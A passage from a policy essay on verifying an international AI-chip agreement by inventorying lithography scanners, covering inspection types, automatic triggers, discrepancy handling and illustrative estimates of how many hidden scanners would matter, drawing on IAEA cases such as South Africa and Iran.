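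Protecting trade secrets should be manageable, because inspectors need to know which machines are present, not how the fab uses them. Staff could cover screens and wafers, and the host could examine the inspectors' cameras beforehand and check each picture for process details before it leaves the site. A company could hide an undeclared scanner by calling its room confidential, so if a room is too sensitive to enter, the host should have to offer another way to check which machines are inside, such as a view from the doorway or a count by an inspector from a neutral country.

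Inspectors who can recognise a modified scanner have usually worked for a chipmaker or a toolmaker, and may want to do so again. The agreement could bar them for a few years from joining a competitor of any fab they had inspected, but their pay would have to be high enough for them to accept that.

### Routine, short-notice and challenge inspections

Inspectors need a legal right to make these visits, and different rights suit different problems.

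| Type | What starts it | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A schedule | Counting tools at declared fabs | The host has time to prepare |
| Short-notice | The inspectorate's choice, usually within a quota | Catching changes at declared sites | Often does not cover undeclared ones |
| Challenge | Suspicion about any site | Checking a possible hidden fab | Somebody usually has to make an accusation |

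Routine visits can be occasional or continuous. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The MIRI post gives the civilian example of American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors. Resident inspectors at a large fab could check every crate that arrived or left, so they would soon notice if a tool moved, but they would not help find undeclared fabs.

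How much notice inspectors should give depends on how quickly the equipment they are looking for could be moved. Workers need days or weeks to disconnect and pack an installed scanner, so inspectors might be able to give two days' notice before visiting a cleanroom. A crated scanner could leave a warehouse by lorry in an afternoon. Inspectors should therefore be able to reach warehouses within hours, or at least have a satellite or drone watch the gates until they arrive.

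The New START treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year. A fixed quota like this reassures the host state, but it also forces inspectors to choose between confirming known fabs and pursuing leads on undeclared ones. A chip agreement should have separate quotas for these two kinds of inspection.

Challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would allow a member to request a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A similar right would help when inspectors know which industrial district a scanner went to but not which building. But states have been reluctant to use challenge rights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that formal challenges go unused when the violator has a powerful patron, because no government wants to make the accusation. They propose that an anomaly in computing activity should trigger an inspection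 automatically, without any state having to request it.

The essay draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, but it gives no figures for this claim. Syria fits the claim. After it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, other members could have demanded a challenge inspection there at any time. None did while Assad was in power, and Russia protected his government in the Security Council. Fear of Russia may not be the only reason, since an accuser may also have to reveal intelligence and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

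Nuclear inspections offer some support for the remedy. Baker reports that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, because the political bar for doing so is much lower there. This suggests that inspectors use their access rights more often when doing so does not start a diplomatic crisis.

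The proposed triggers concern computing, but the idea would transfer to fabs. An inspection might follow automatically if:

- an undeclared building appeared on two of the inspectors' independent lists;
- a declared warehouse or closed fab used more than an agreed amount of power;
- a supplier's engineers had serviced a scanner at an address missing from the declaration;
- a gap in the tool balance remained unexplained after a set time.

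Most triggered visits would find nothing wrong. Suppose two of 300 candidate buildings are hidden fabs, and a rule flags 80 percent of hidden fabs and 5 percent of other buildings. It would flag one or two hidden fabs and about 15 other buildings, so roughly nine visits in ten would be false alarms. That many false alarms would be embarrassing if each visit were a formal accusation. But if everyone expects most visits to find nothing wrong, a state has less reason to take offence and less excuse to refuse.

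States will accept automatic triggers for site visits more readily if they know the rules in advance, but a state that knows the power limit that triggers a visit can stay just below it. The agreement could publish the triggers and also give the inspectorate a number of visits to use as it likes.

In an agreement between only the United States and China, too many challenges could be a bigger danger than too few, the reverse of the problem the essay describes. Neither country has a patron that the other needs to fear angering more than the country itself, and in June 2026 American officials suggested, without publishing any evidence, that China had an EUV scanner. Triggers would still help, because a government could point to an agreed test instead of its own suspicions, and its rival could see whether the test had been met.

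Satellites and other national intelligence would remain important in either kind of agreement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with such monitoring and seven that forbid concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They recommend that a wider AI treaty also protect such monitoring. For fabs, a ban on concealment could cover camouflage, buried power lines and false roofs over cooling equipment. Inspectors could then object to concealment without first proving what was hidden.

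Whatever triggers a request for an inspection, the state can refuse it, as North Korea did when the IAEA asked to see its two suspected waste sites. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as itself a violation, or let the other parties presume the state is hiding something worse. An essay for AI Frontiers goes further and argues that refusing inspectors would justify pressure, and ultimately sabotage, even if nobody knew what was inside the site. It says states already treat enrichment plants this way because they are very hard to hide.

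That analogy is only partly right. Other governments have suspected North Korea's plant at Kangson for years, but it remains undeclared and closed to inspectors, and the country now has nuclear weapons. China or the United States could also withstand far more pressure than Iraq could in 1995. A refusal would still be useful evidence if inspectors had asked for something specific and could show why. A state would have a much weaker excuse for denying access to one building where suppliers' records show a scanner than for objecting to a general search.

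## Resolving discrepancies and judging whether the declaration is complete

A refusal gives inspectors something definite to report, but more often they will find a small mismatch, such as a scanner that appears in a supplier's records but not in the declaration, and the state will say it wants to help. No chip agreement exists to set out what happens next, so the procedure below is a proposal based on how the IAEA has handled nuclear discrepancies.

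### From a mismatch to an answer

Inspectors should first recheck their own data. They may have misread a serial number, counted a rebuilt machine twice or used the wrong cut-off date. Someone other than the analyst who found the mismatch should repeat the work.

If the mismatch remains, inspectors should ask the state a specific question, such as "Where has scanner 2281 been since June 2023?" To answer it, the state would need to give a place, a buyer or a scrapping record, any of which inspectors can check, whereas it could answer "Is your list complete?" with a simple yes. However, a specific question reveals what the inspectors know. They could disguise this by asking about twenty scanners, seventeen of which they have already traced. The state's answers about those seventeen would also show how far to trust its answers about the other three.

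Next, inspectors should examine the period or site concerned, as the IAEA team did when it narrowed South Africa's discrepancy by going back over particular production runs and shutdowns. For a scanner, that means the months after its last confirmed service visit and the building it stood in. If the state then finds the machine, it can correct its declaration, and it faces no penalty if it does so during the correction period. Inspectors should still ask how the machine was left out, because a leasing company that forgot one scanner may have forgotten others.

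The inspectorate can then close the case, keep it open or report it. It should close a case only when inspectors have seen the machine or when someone outside the state's control confirms what happened to it. Keeping a case open is reasonable if the stakes are low, as when the IAEA gave lower priority to the discrepancy at South Africa's plant for low-enriched uranium. But an open case needs a review date, or everyone may forget it.

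Iran shows how long the process can take when a state does not cooperate. In 2019 the IAEA identified questions about possible undeclared nuclear material there and asked Iran to respond (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to an IAEA statement. In June 2025 the director general told the agency's board that Iran had repeatedly given either no answer or no technically credible one, and had tried to sanitise the locations. The IAEA therefore concluded that the three sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (IAEA, 2025).

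Iran's silence delayed a finding by about six years but did not prevent one. The delay did limited harm if the programme had ended long before. But a hidden scanner could keep printing wafers during such a delay, so a chip agreement should set a deadline for answers, perhaps 90 days, after which inspectors would report on the evidence they had.

### Telling mistakes from concealment

Each common explanation for a missing machine implies other things that inspectors can look for:

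| Explanation | What inspectors should also find | What would cast doubt on it |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | An older document with the right entry | The document surfaces only after they ask |
| Lost records | Gaps for ordinary tools of the same age or owner | Only the most capable machines lack papers |
| Scrapped machine | Remains, or a buyer for the parts | Someone keeps ordering parts for it |
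| Concealment | Continued servicing, or a story that changes with the evidence | The machine was in plain view at a declared site |

Evidence of servicing is especially useful for testing a claim that a scanner has been scrapped, because a scanner that keeps working needs parts from ASML or another source. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, argues that China's immersion scanners would degrade significantly within a year without ASML's regular maintenance. That estimate may be too short, because CNAS was making a case for cutting off the maintenance and some Chinese fabs already use outside engineers.

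Inspectors can also examine the mistakes together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a declaration omits 1 percent of a state's etchers but 6 of its 100 immersion scanners. Scanners should be the easiest machines to track, so their error rate should be lower. If each scanner had an independent 1 percent chance of being omitted, the chance of omitting six or more would be less than one in a thousand. However, the omissions may not be independent. If all six scanners belonged to one bankrupt leasing company, a single mistake could explain them.

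Inspectors do not need to prove intent before they act, because a missing machine is a problem whatever the reason. The agreement could require the state to compensate, for example by sealing another scanner until the missing one is found.

### How many missing scanners would matter

The IAEA plans its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium-235 because that is roughly enough for a first bomb. A chip agreement could derive a similar figure for scanners by starting from the quantity of AI chips it wants to prevent and working backwards:

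scanners = chips ÷ (good chips per wafer × wafers per scanner per month × months)

One possible starting point is the largest data centre that satellites might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten put its computing power at about that of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If we assume each home-made chip does 40 percent of an H100's work, the violator needs 25,000 chips. An *American Affairs* article assumed 30 good chips per wafer for Chinese production, and at that yield the violator needs about 830 wafers. A scanner that prints 3,650 wafers a month, the earlier illustrative rate, would finish them in a week.

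Assumptions less favourable to the violator do not change the result much. If 65 large chips fit on a wafer (again an assumption), the 20 percent yield in the American Enterprise Institute report means 13 of them work. If the fab also uses immersion scanners for all 80 lithography steps, one scanner prints about 2,010 wafers a month and needs about a month to print enough for the 25,000 chips.

The table gives the number of scanners that would have to run for a full year to make three different quantities:

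| Quantity | Chips | Scanners, favourable case | Scanners, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 250,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Huawei's reported target for 2026 | 1,600,000 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

These numbers, though they look implausibly small, agree with Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate that the 90 or so scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers. At 3,650 wafers a month each, 90 scanners would print 3.9 million a year.

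But a scanner can't make chips alone. The violator would also need the rest of a production line, plus high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Few companies make that memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the packaging. If inspectors could track both well, they could tolerate more uncertainty about scanners. Otherwise, the threshold is a single scanner for an agreement with a tight limit, and between one and five scanners for an agreement meant to prevent production on Huawei's scale.

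Whether inspectors could detect so small an omission depends on the check and on the size of the fleet. The following figures apply the invented error rates from the earlier capacity test to Shilov's estimate of 343 immersion scanners in China, and to a country with 20:

| Check | Smallest clear omission, fleet of 343 | Smallest clear omission, fleet of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers, if suppliers' records are complete | 1 | 1 |
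| Capacity test with scanner logs and mask sets | about 31 | about 2 |
| Capacity test with estimates only | about 69 | about 4 |

For most countries, the production checks could detect omissions almost as small as the threshold. For China, they could detect only much larger ones, and only serial-number records could reveal an omission of two or three scanners. Those records are weakest for second-hand and Chinese-built machines, so inspectors should focus most of their effort on those machines.

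### What "no evidence" means

If the inspectorate reports that it found no evidence that the list is incomplete, this does not by itself show that the list is complete, because the report would be true even if no one had searched. Its value depends on how likely the search was to find an omission.

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state that claims to have nothing more to declare may need to provide a great deal of evidence of different kinds.

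The IAEA strengthened its wording on South Africa from "no evidence" in 1992 to "reasonable to conclude" in 1993. According to the Belfer Center, it did not conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities until its statement for 2010. South Africa had by then accepted an Additional Protocol, so the stronger wording rested on wider access as well as 19 years of work.

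Politicians described the agency's findings less carefully than the agency did. In February 1995 a British MP asked if the government would request an investigation into whether South Africa had hidden finished warheads from the inspectors. According to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in Parliament, the minister David Davis replied that the agency had "confirmed" South Africa's non-nuclear status in 1993 and that Britain had no plans to ask for another investigation. The agency had reported only that its findings were consistent with South Africa's account and that it had no indication of anything left over.

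The IAEA still uses graded conclusions. Of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material. A chip inspectorate could copy this distinction by giving a limited endorsement to a state that had passed the count but not yet the wider search.

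Conclusions can also lapse. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records that the agency was unable to repeat its strongest conclusion for one state. A chip agreement should likewise require a new judgement each year, since a whistleblower may come forward years later and cast doubt on a baseline that had looked complete.

States with nothing to declare need some scrutiny too. An older arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material exempts some states from submitting an initial report. In 2025 the IAEA said that this and related limits "significantly affected" its ability to draw a sound conclusion about these states. A chip agreement should therefore require a country without fabs to submit a signed declaration of "none".

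The inspectors' conclusion would be most informative if it included the size of omission they could have found. For example, they could write, "Our checks had about a 90 percent chance of finding an omission of five or more immersion scanners. We found none, but we cannot exclude a smaller omission."

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that inspectors begin with a 20 percent suspicion that a state is hiding scanners, and that their checks would catch concealment 80 percent of the time. Out of 100 such states, 20 would be hiding something and the checks would expose 16 of them. If all 80 honest states pass, 84 states get a clean result, and 4 of those are hiding scanners:

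4 ÷ 84 ≈ 5 percent

The clean result cut the suspicion from 20 percent to about 5. These numbers are illustrative, and the final figure depends heavily on both the initial suspicion and the chance that the checks would find an omission. If the suspicion had started at 50 percent, it would still be 17 percent after a clean result. If the omission were so small that the checks had only a 20 percent chance of finding it, a suspicion of 20 percent would fall only to 17. The same inspection can therefore be good evidence against a large omission but almost no evidence against a small one.

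A second check of the same quality would reduce the suspicion from 5 percent to 1, but only if it could succeed where the first had failed. Two checks that both rely on the fab's production database may fail together. Suppose that three-quarters of each check's failures happen because the state has falsified that database:

| Clean checks | Remaining suspicion, independent checks | Remaining suspicion, shared database |
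|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 3.6% |

With a shared database, the third check adds almost nothing. An inspectorate that treated the three checks as independent would report a risk of one in 500 when the real risk is about one in 28.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for AI agreements, intended to be largely independent, but they note that two could fail at once. If violators could train AI on networks of thousands of consumer devices, the safeguards built into AI chips and those attached to them from outside would both become much less useful, because both work by monitoring AI chips. Fab inspectors should look for such shared weaknesses before they combine their results. For example, records of lens deliveries, records of resist sales and a fab's logs are better evidence together than three extracts from the logs, because they are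 less likely to all be wrong for the same reason.

### Who decides, and who may disagree

In the nuclear system, the IAEA's staff assess the evidence and its board decides whether a state has broken its obligations. Member governments can still reach their own view. In early 1993, parts of the American government publicly doubted South Africa's declaration even though the IAEA had found no evidence against it.

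The United States was suspicious before South Africa submitted its declaration. In July 1991, the week South Africa signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the CIA's *South Africa: Verifying Nuclear Compliance*, an item in a classified daily briefing, predicted that the government would probably be reluctant to declare HEU it had made into weapon components and might even keep a stockpile of them. The prediction was reasonable, but Armscor had been returning its HEU to the AEC since March.

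The doubts became public in early 1993. James Woolsey, the director of the CIA, said that "we have some concerns about the accuracy of South Africa's declaration", according to the Los Angeles Times. The White House had gone further in January, raising "serious questions" in a report it sent to Congress a day before President Bush left office. The State Department was milder and called verification complicated and slow. Leonard Spector of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the discrepancies might have an innocent explanation, such as uranium lost during enrichment.

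Iraq had recently given officials good reason to distrust initial declarations. Woolsey told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1993) on 24 February that Iraq had initially declared about 10,000 chemical munitions and that the total had since grown to nearly 150,000.

Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* (2006) show that the CIA director's Nonproliferation Center and the State Department's intelligence bureau also disagreed over whether South Africa's declaration was honest. They considered the possibility that South Africa had sent some of the material abroad.

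*South Africa comes clean*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presents de Klerk's March 1993 disclosure as a response to charges by American officials and the African National Congress that South Africa might have hidden bomb components. Five days after the disclosure, the CIA's *South Africa: Reactions to Nuclear Disclosure* (1993) still noted concerns about whether the declaration was complete.

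The doubters were right that South Africa was concealing something, but as far as anyone knows they were wrong about the uranium. The National Security Archive wrote in 2006 that no evidence of deception in the declaration had emerged since majority rule began. This is fairly strong evidence that the declaration was honest, because the new government had little reason to protect its predecessor's secrets. In Syria, a change of government led inspectors to undeclared bombs within eighteen months.

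Secrecy about South Africa's declaration made the public argument over it worse. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the country appeared to have enriched more than 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) of uranium. The Independent quoted the anti-apartheid campaigner Abdul Minty citing leaks that suggested a stockpile of 350 kilograms. Yet South Africa had declared about 921 kilograms of HEU, according to Albright's later study. The lower figures may have covered only weapons-grade material, but outsiders could not tell whether the declared figure was too low because it was secret. The number of scanners in a country is much less sensitive, so a chip inspectorate should publish totals and its margin of error even if it keeps locations secret.

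A chip agreement should let any member record a dissent, but ask that member to share its evidence confidentially with the inspectorate. In the 2026 ASML dispute, American officials withheld their documents, so nobody could test the accusation. Inspectors who disagree with their agency's conclusion should be able to attach a minority opinion, which would show governments where the evidence was weak.

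Voting is harder to arrange, because an accused state with a veto can block any finding against it. If it has no vote and the agreement has only two members, the accuser decides alone. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore need a technical staff that both sides trusted to state the facts, and each government would then decide for itself whether to stay in it.

### How much certainty is enough

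No verification system offers certainty. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, then US secretary of state, who told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had enough layers of checks to do its job. They point out that states demand more certainty when cheating would endanger them more. Governments waited decades for workable verification before agreeing to ban chemical weapons, but they banned biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

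An imperfect baseline may be acceptable because inspectors can improve it later. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. Governments that wait for a perfect list may end up with none, while the number of scanners keeps growing.

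Later monitoring would also give inspectors repeated chances to find a working scanner. If service records, resist sales and informants together gave them a 20 percent chance each year (an invented figure), they would have about an even chance of finding it within three years and an 89 percent chance within ten.

But even under the unfavourable assumptions above, a scanner could print more than 900,000 good chips in three years if the rest of the line kept up. Harack and colleagues write that secret chip production would make an account based on known chips misleading, so an error in the tool baseline would carry over into the chip baseline. The improvement Baker hopes for may also come late. The nuclear system became much stronger only after Iraq had nearly built a weapon despite inspections.

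A scanner in storage makes no chips, and later monitoring would probably never find it, but it could help a state expand production quickly after leaving the agreement. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on MIRI's draft treaty, describes a similar risk that a country joins, builds up a chip supply chain and then withdraws. That is why the draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. A state with a stored scanner would still need time to install it and get a whole production line working around it.

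Because existing chips are also hard to trace, only so much precision about scanners is worth demanding. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. In the first year or two, those chips could give a violator more computing power than a hidden scanner would. After that, the scanner would matter more as the chips wear out.

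An imperfect baseline seems good enough for an agreement that caps production at a high level, provided that inspectors also monitor servicing, memory and packaging from the start. Under such a cap, one or two missing scanners would add little to what the state may legally make. An agreement that halts almost all production needs a more complete baseline, because a single working line would be a serious violation. Governments that want a halt could begin with a cap and lower it as inspectors account for more of the machines, which would also give a state a reason to help them finish the count.
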